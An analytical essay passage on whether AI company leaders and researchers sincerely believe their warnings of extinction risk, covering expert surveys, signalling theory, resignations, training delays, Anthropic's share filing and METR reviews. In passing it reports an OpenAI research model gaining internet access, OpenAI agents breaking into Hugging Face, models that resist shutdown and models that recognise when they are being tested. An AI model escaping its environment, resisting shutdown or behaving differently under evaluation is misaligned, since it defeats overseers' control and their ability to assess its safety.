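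People more easily believe what flatters them, even when they are sincere, but a flattering belief can still be true. In July 2026, the victim of a break-in confirmed that the builders' high opinion of their systems' hacking skills was justified. Ball's argument is stronger against predictions of extinction, which no event has tested.

He is also right that the people who build AI are experts on only part of the question. In one common scenario, an AI designs and releases a deadly virus, and Coxon would have learned little about the biology involved from three years of training language models. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that such a plan would most likely fail, because biological parts have to come together in the right order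 and under the right conditions.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained to Scripps News that the predictions cannot be proved or disproved. If so, social influence can shape people's beliefs about them more easily. A group who wrongly think AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone may go on agreeing with each other for years, whereas engineers who wrongly think a bridge will hold ten lorries will find out when they test it.

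### Circles, self-selection and careers

According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the aim of developing AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and they attracted many employees who shared that aim. Coxon reports that Anthropic staff are afraid, but if they joined because they were already afraid, their fear does not show that they saw anything alarming once they got there.

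Self-selection can make a large difference to how dangerous a group thinks AI is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it started, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023 to a question with nearly the same wording. Some of the gap may come from the small change in wording, the different way of recording answers, or more than two years of progress in AI. But nobody was paying the attendees to worry about AI, and their interest in attending seems to have been enough to set them apart.

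Worried people can become more worried by talking to each other. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of Colorado residents, mostly liberal in Boulder and mostly conservative in Colorado Springs, discuss climate change and two other political subjects. The participants mostly heard new arguments for what they already thought. Afterward, people in nearly every group privately gave more extreme answers than before, and the members of each group agreed with each other more.

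The world of AI safety is small, so Anthropic, MIRI and the AI Futures Project are not three independent sources for the same fear. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027", also used to work at MIRI. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion of strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others from October 2013. That discussion is awkward for critics too, because it shows that Amodei was already afraid eight years before Anthropic existed.

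People who leave an AI company over safety can make a career of working on it. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded an alignment non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Upton Sinclair said that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. Someone who runs an organisation against AI risk would lose income, colleagues and reputation by deciding that the risk was small.

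This might explain why a belief lasts but not how it started, since Christiano and Kokotajlo were worried before they had these jobs. Like Coxon, they could also have earned more by staying. Sinclair's remark applies equally to employees who stay at an AI company, because they have a reason to think the danger is manageable or that their employer is the best one to manage it.

Former employees also disagree. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Khlaaf, who also left OpenAI, thinks such claims are unscientific. Journalists seldom interview people who left AI companies for reasons unrelated to risk, such as boredom.

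### The pressure to sound calm

Scientists may also understate a danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer compared earlier predictions about the climate with what had happened since. They found that climate scientists, whom critics had often accused of alarmism, had more often predicted too little change than too much. In 2001, for example, the UN climate panel's best estimate was that sea level had risen by less than 2 millimetres a year since 1990, while satellites measured about 3.3. Brysse and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it to a professional norm of restraint, under which a dramatic claim can make a scientist look emotional or biased.

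AI researchers may feel something similar. Coxon wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduces, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Few people could confirm this, and Coxon had an interest in making the fear look widespread. But the claim is plausible, because "Pacing the Frontier" left out the worst outcomes and was signed by people who were privately terrified.

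The same person can be under pressure to sound calm, which affects what he says, and belong to a closed circle, which affects what he believes. Someone whose friends have persuaded him that the chance of extinction is 40% might say 10% on television. If the true chance is 1%, he is still exaggerating the danger, even though he has understated his belief.

Whether the pressure to understate or to exaggerate is stronger in AI probably depends on the speaker. A company head in front of regulators, or a professor who wants colleagues' respect, has good reason to understate the risk. A campaigner or a former employee with a large following gets more attention for a higher estimate. Journalists then choose whom to quote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimates of 11 well-known people, which range from more than 99% to less than 0.01%, with a median of about 20%, four times the researchers'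 median of 5% in 2023. Even if most researchers understate what they believe, the public probably hears more frightening opinions than a typical researcher holds.

Brysse and colleagues could determine whether climate scientists had exaggerated by comparing their predictions with measured sea levels. Predictions of human extinction can't be checked against any comparable measurement, so the climate result shows that experts suspected of alarmism can be too cautious, but not that AI researchers are.

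### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

If company interests produced the fear, people without a company to promote should be less worried. Three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, show the opposite pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives risk estimates of 10–20% for Hinton, who has left Google, and 20% for Bengio, a professor in Montreal. LeCun, who runs an AI company, puts the risk below 0.01%.

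Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and neither LeCun's optimism nor Amodei's fear is insincere just because of his company. Still, this is the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were a sales technique.

Hinton and Bengio may have other incentives. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, which fits Ng's description of playing the saviour. Ball might add that when scientists warn that their work could end the world, they also imply that it is very important. Hinton and Bengio have also known each other for decades and could have influenced each other. But LeCun has known both for just as long and disagrees with them, so their shared background did not lead all three to the same conclusion.

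### Four surveys of experts

Surveys can reach people who have no following and no reason to defend a public position. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of them. Alexander uses her 2024 survey, which had 1,580 respondents, to argue that the fear is not a corporate invention. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind the disagreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the others, since it finds that extinction is the main worry for very few researchers.

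| | Who answered | Share of those invited | What they answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's 2024 survey | 1,580 people who presented papers at AI conferences | 15% in the 2023 round | How likely is extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | Over half gave 10% or more |
| Field | 111 people, mostly academics | About 10% | Do you agree with these nine statements? | 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
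| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% where the team could track it | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe within five years? | At least 10% for 18 of them |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers posted online | About 4% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |

**Grace's surveys.** In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes how the 2023 survey was run and says that the other years were very similar. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and offered to pay them. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people already worried about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies.

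Critics, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the wording of the extinction question encourages the idea that AI threatens humanity. Grace had tried three versions of the question, and all produced a median of 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Alexander quotes a higher figure for 2024 but does not say which version of the question it comes from, so it may reflect growing worry or just a different version.

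Grace's best evidence against bias comes from people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so worried people being keener to take part cannot explain the result. But it is odd that people who had barely thought about the question gave the same median answer as everyone else. Many of them may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts calls the numbers rough estimates and doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts.

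Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the work. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others saw it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. This difference seems to explain much of their disagreement about AI's dangers.

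Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, if people who already worry are more likely to read safety research. Or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the fear from the same friends, as critics of closed circles would expect. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, two of which argued that AI is dangerous, and the texts hardly changed their opinions.

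Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study with experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The team invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than those who do not.

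The experts' figures look more alarming than Grace's but are for much smaller disasters. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction, from AI with dangerous capabilities, assuming that nobody took new precautions. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

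These surveys are all about a year old or older, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

### A serious risk that few people worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2024, the same year as Grace's. Researchers most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) as their greatest worry, and more of them named hype than existential risk.

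O'Donovan's result is consistent with Grace's, because the same group of researchers could produce both. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of filling the news with misinformation. All of them might name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is likely and already happening. Grace would find that everyone put extinction at 10% or more, and O'Donovan would find that nobody named it as their greatest worry.

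Something close to this happened in Grace's own 2023 survey. Gizmodo reported that more than 80% of the researchers were extremely or substantially concerned about AI spreading misinformation, and the median estimate of the probability of extinction was still 5%. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so some respondents must have agreed with both.

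The ranking also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified dangers (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories make up at most 12%, which would put the combined category at the top of the list, although not everyone in it was thinking of a catastrophe.

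Neither team was neutral about the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. Jack Stilgoe, one of O'Donovan's co-authors, has warned against regulations built around "a future fantasy", in a remark Ball quotes. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that figure counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable answers came from about 4% of the people they emailed.

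Still, the two results are hard to reconcile. A 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 million expected deaths. We would expect someone who took that figure literally to worry more about extinction than about fake news. Most researchers either do not rank their worries by expected deaths or do not hold their extinction estimates very firmly. They can sincerely give a pollster a number without believing it the way Hubinger or Soares does.

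### What agreement outside the companies can show

The surveys make a purely corporate explanation of the warnings very hard to defend. Most respondents to Grace's 2024 survey were academics. Field's industry respondents, of whom there were at most 18, were more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. In O'Donovan and colleagues' much larger sample, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Working in industry therefore does not seem to make researchers afraid.

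Grace's surveys also suggest that the warnings are sincere. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both 2023 and 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old with nothing to sell and Anthropic did not exist.

Agreement between outsiders is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may share a mistake. Researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are less likely to cancel out in a large sample than independent errors would be. If the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the average answer of n people is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people with independent errors. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the average answer of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey would be about as accurate as that of five independent researchers.

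By 2016 many AI researchers could have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, or at least read about it, and nearly all had grown up with films in which machines turn on their makers. Some of their agreement that year could have come from the book or the films, though none of it could have come from Anthropic's marketing.

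## What warners' conduct shows about their beliefs

A researcher risks nothing by giving a frightening answer in a survey, and a company head who posts a warning on X may not risk much more. Sceptics therefore also look at whether warners resign, give up money, hold back products or stop building AI. Economists have theories about statements that people can make without risk and about acts that require a sacrifice, and both help in judging this evidence.

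### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so that people could make it whether or not they believed it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not and sends a message about it. If the two want the same outcome, the adviser has no reason to lie. As their interests diverge, the adviser can credibly pass on less detail, and beyond a certain point nothing.

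A company head who gains a little from public fear may still get across that the danger is high rather than low, but listeners should not read much into whether he puts it at 10% or 20%. A simple model illustrates the reasoning. In it, a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A government wants its rules to be exactly as strict as the danger is great, an adviser wants them 0.1 stricter than that, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rules and what it wants. The adviser would inflate any figures the government took literally, so the government can learn at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the adviser wanted rules at least 0.25 stricter, the government would learn nothing.

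Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signals is about employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. Suppose employers pay graduates 1 unit more than other people, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 units of pay for an able student and 1.5 for a less able one. Only able students will find the degree worthwhile, so it identifies them even if it taught them nothing. A costly signal is an act like this one, which is a greater burden for someone who lacks a quality or belief than for someone who has it.

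Giving up a million dollars in shares is evidence that a warner believes the warning, because the sacrifice is easier for someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years. The financial loss is the same whatever the person believes, but someone who expects such a disaster has less use for the money and may be ashamed of how they earned it.

### A worked example

The percentages in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for people who warn about AI. A believer here is a warner who really thinks AI may cause serious harm. The listener in the example starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a warner is a believer.

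| What the warner does | Believers who would do it | Non-believers who would do it | Chance that the warner is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a free statement | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives up a fortune | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Gives up a fortune and can expect fame | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Keeps the fortune, with no fame on offer | 80% | 98% | 45% |

In a group of 500 believers and 500 non-believers, the first row means that 450 believers and 300 non-believers make the statement, so 60% of the people who make it (450 of 750) are sincere. In the second row, 100 believers and 10 non-believers give up a fortune, so 91% of the people who do so (100 of 110) are sincere. If the hope of fame raises the number of non-believers who do so from 10 to 50, the share falls to 67% (100 of 150).

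Each result depends on the ratio between the two percentages in its row. A sacrifice that most believers wouldn't make can still be strong evidence if hardly any non-believers would make it. The last row is relevant to the argument over people who stay at AI companies. Most believers in the example also keep their money, so keeping it lowers the estimate only from 50% to 45%.

### What Amodei, Altman and Musk said before they had companies to promote

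Someone who has no AI company yet has less reason to give warnings about AI that they don't believe. When Dario Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, he did not work in the technology industry, as Alexander points out. By July 2017 Amodei was an employee at OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano made up the whole safety team. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped to find ways to get newcomers to cooperate. He makes much the same argument in his essays of autumn 2026.

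Sam Altman warned about superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI. In May he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether people could stop the development of AI. He thought almost certainly not, and suggested it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A private message is usually better evidence of belief than a blog post, but Altman wanted Musk's support and knew that Musk was afraid of AI, so he had a reason to sound worried.

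Musk's fear of AI was already well known. In 2014 he said that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and compared developing it to summoning a demon. His conduct has been less consistent than his statements. He founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter. A pause would also have helped a new company like xAI catch up.

These statements are strong evidence against the theory that AI companies made up the danger to promote themselves, but weaker evidence of what the three men believe today. Someone who believed a warning in 2015 may still be repeating it in 2026 because it has become useful. The early warnings also brought some reward, since a dramatic opinion about the future attracts attention even to people with nothing to sell.

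The warnings also became more forceful as the companies grew. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that as AI systems became more powerful he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly". Between March and July of that year, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion. A sincere person would speak up more as the danger came closer, but so would a salesman with more to sell, so the change does not help to distinguish them.

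### What people gave up by resigning

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put shares he had already earned at risk. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million, and Kokotajlo described the shares as about 85% of his family's net worth. In May *Vox* reported on the agreements, and OpenAI then said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, so Kokotajlo seems to have lost little or nothing. But he could not have known that when he refused, and what a person expects to lose is better evidence of belief than what they actually lose. He was also almost unknown to the public then and could not count on becoming famous.

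Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and that Jacob Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though Coxon has not published a figure. Someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited until November, so the timing of his resignation is better evidence of his beliefs than the resignation itself. If the shares vest in instalments, as they do at most start-ups, waiting until then would have earned him only the first instalment.

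Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a motive to attack Anthropic alone, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The possibility that he wanted fame is a more serious complication. Big Technology argues that speaking out is good marketing for whistleblowers, which would put Coxon in the third row of the table. But he had to decide before anyone knew how the public would react. Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic seven months earlier with a similar message and reached a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience. Judging by Sharma's experience, Coxon could expect some attention but hardly a celebrity's career.

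David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It is unclear how much money Robinson gave up. Since OpenAI changed its policy in 2024, departing critics have had less reason to fear losing shares they have already earned, so leaving in protest probably costs them less than it cost Kokotajlo. Robinson's complaint was also about how OpenAI behaves, and someone could resign over that without expecting AI to kill anyone.

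Most worried people do not resign. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and only a few have left publicly over safety. If Coxon is right that colleagues widely share his fears, nearly all frightened employees stay, and the 20% chance of resigning in the worked example is much too high for them. A lower figure would not weaken the evidence from a resignation as long as non-believers resigned even more rarely, but it would make staying even less informative.

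### Delays, pauses and a postponed share offering

A company can also give something up for its beliefs, although outsiders find it harder to check how much. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, which it had planned to begin in November, until January at the earliest. The company wanted the extra time, six weeks or more, to work on security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

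Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the effect much lower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), they modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, so much of its research does not have to wait.

The estimate is of the benefit to the world, but the strength of a signal depends on how much the company loses. A company might lose a major customer to a rival because its model came out six weeks late, even if the delay made the world no safer. But if Anthropic's research slips by only a few days, the company probably loses little too.

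*Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's article on techtrenches.dev, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into greater capabilities, because the company decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt. The engineer accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because it disclosed the delay in the registration document for its share offering on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

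In that document, Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The weights are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns, so a company that did not believe in catastrophe at all might also accept a delay to protect them. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it first seems.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise does not show that caution is profitable, because investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to them. Still, the delay evidently did not frighten investors much.

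Two earlier delays may have done Anthropic more commercial harm. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to release new models. He held the model back for nearly a week of tests, which suggested that it was less dangerous than the staff had feared. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos from general release from February to June 2026. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company only trying to look careful could have chosen a shorter wait, although restricting access also had commercial attractions.

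OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both decisions slowed OpenAI at a time of intense competition. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. OpenAI could have wanted to avoid these consequences without believing that AI threatens humanity. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the escape seriously, but only weak evidence about its leaders'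 views on extinction.

Altman's postponement of OpenAI's share offering is even weaker evidence of belief. On 12 September he ruled out a listing in 2026, calling the year an "ill-advised moment" because of the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. She had also said that the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). So Altman gave up an option that OpenAI did not expect to use. Anthropic, whose leaders had warned at least as loudly, listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

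A company's promise to slow down if all its rivals do is weak evidence that it believes its own warnings, because the promise requires nothing until they agree and a company that didn't believe the warnings could make it just as easily. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but said that it would work only if the other leading laboratories took part. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that the call did not seem genuine to him and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Amodei's September essay had the same weakness. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only thing Anthropic undertook to do alone was to let outsiders watch. The November delay,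 though small, is better evidence than either proposal because it did not depend on rivals.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Such pacing would make companies' behaviour safer and easier to interpret. If a company published its training schedule in advance and opened its computing records, outsiders could tell whether a delay had happened and estimate what it cost.

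### "Why are they still building it?"

In a resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon anticipates the most obvious objection to the warners' sincerity, which is that people who thought their work had a 10% chance of killing everyone would surely stop. Resignations and six-week delays don't answer this objection, because the companies go on training larger models.

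People who warn about AI while building it usually explain that rivals would continue if they stopped. Amodei gives a fuller answer in his November essay, where he writes that he founded Anthropic because a careful company could make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt its safety methods, and they compete for the same recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

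The reply makes sense if Anthropic's safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amodei thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stops and its rivals carry on. If Anthropic continues, its safety work lowers the chance by 4 percentage points and the extra competition raises it by 1, for a total of 12%. Someone who believed these figures would have a good reason to keep building, even though 12% is a terrible risk. If the extra competition added 5 points instead, the total would be 16%, and the same person ought to stop.

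The calculation also assumes that nobody follows Anthropic's example. Suppose instead that stopping has a probability q of causing a general slowdown, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 5%. The risk after stopping is then 15 − 10q per cent, which equals the 12% risk of continuing when q is 0.3. A company head who thinks that stopping has a better than 30% chance of causing a general slowdown should therefore stop, even if the company's safety work is as useful as he believes.

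Both assumptions are open to challenge. Zvi argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by racing to the front itself, and that the company could set a good example from second place. Coxon is optimistic about coordination and thinks incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have made an agreement between American laboratories more feasible. He thinks that trying to speed up alignment research while taking part in the race requires extraordinary confidence that there is no better option.

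The companies' reply relies heavily on the fear of China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. When American laboratories release fewer new models, their Chinese rivals have less to copy. The article concludes that the US would lose some of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it. If that is right, China is a poor reason for the American companies to refuse to slow down together, although a single company that stopped would still lose ground to its American rivals.

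Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This goes further than the reply about rivals, which would justify building even a dangerous system as long as other people's systems were worse. Zvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe AI is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Until Amodei names the evidence that would make Anthropic stop, it is hard to hold the company to the promise, so the promise is weak evidence of what he believes.

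People can give a coherent reason for what they do that isn't their real reason. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI by shaping the industry has to stay near the front, so he raises money, buys chips and hires the best researchers. Someone who wants to get rich, or to be remembered for building the most important technology in history, does the same. Altman's 2015 email to Musk fits all three motives. He may have thought that Google was careless, or he may have wanted to be first, and he may not have known which mattered more to him.

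Some critics who press the objection accept that the builders are sincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned about alignment, but he complains that a safety-minded company makes it look acceptable for anyone to build AI. Albergotti, a technology editor, judges from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, and someone who accepts it can still think Amodei and Clark are doing something wrong.

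Anthropic's leaders have more freedom to slow down than most executives. Zvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, that the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. The company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If a founder became convinced today that Anthropic should stop, stopping would be far more expensive than in 2021.

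How a company divides its resources may reveal more about its beliefs than whether it continues developing AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That looks low for a company whose head of alignment research has publicly expressed a fear of extinction. But one week may not be typical, and safety research may depend more on people's time than on computing power. Spending on safety would have been a better measure, but Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for it.

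### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company files a registration document, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue the company over a false statement or a serious omission in it, and they do not usually have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In Anthropic's S-1, 93 of the 335 pages are about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and harm that may be too large for the insurance industry to cover. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages to describe its risks.

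A company may lose a lawsuit for failing to mention a danger, but it is unlikely to lose one for listing a danger that never arrives. Cautious lawyers would therefore put extinction in the document even if nobody at the company believed in it. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word it. Such documents also normally list many risks, so the length of Anthropic's list is weak evidence about the company's sincerity.

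Zvi found that Anthropic's S-1 mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound as normal as possible. If Anthropic were using fear of extinction to excite investors, it would probably not tone that fear down in its offering document. But the contrast with its public warnings also raises doubt about its candour. Amodei publicly asks for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, while by Zvi's account Anthropic tells investors in the S-1 that it must automate its own research or lose to its rivals. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic wants a rule that binds everyone, but someone who read only one would get a very different idea of the company from someone who read only the other.

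The paperwork also supports Coxon's claim that models now know when people are testing them, which he described to Mills as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In the draft prospectus that Hindustan Times describes, Anthropic wrote that its models' possible awareness of evaluations significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Coxon had left before the S-1 became public, and he did not invent this claim to make his resignation more dramatic.

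### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews these reports. Reviewers who have the unredacted text can compare it with the public version. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it had received the unredacted report, had read a February version and a revised March version, and would publish an update if changes in the final text affected its opinion.

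In a later report, covering the period up to mid-July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

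METR found that Anthropic's public evidence made its monitoring look better than it was. That is a normal fault in a company that wants customers to feel safe, but it is hard to reconcile with a strategy of exaggerating danger to sell models. The formal report's low rating matches what Evan Hubinger and Coxon said about current models in September, so it does not contradict the frightening posts.

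METR's work also broadly supports Amodei's public claim that AI has begun to speed up the building of AI. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to the company's data and staff. On 5 November they reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with the help of AI. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to three times as fast.

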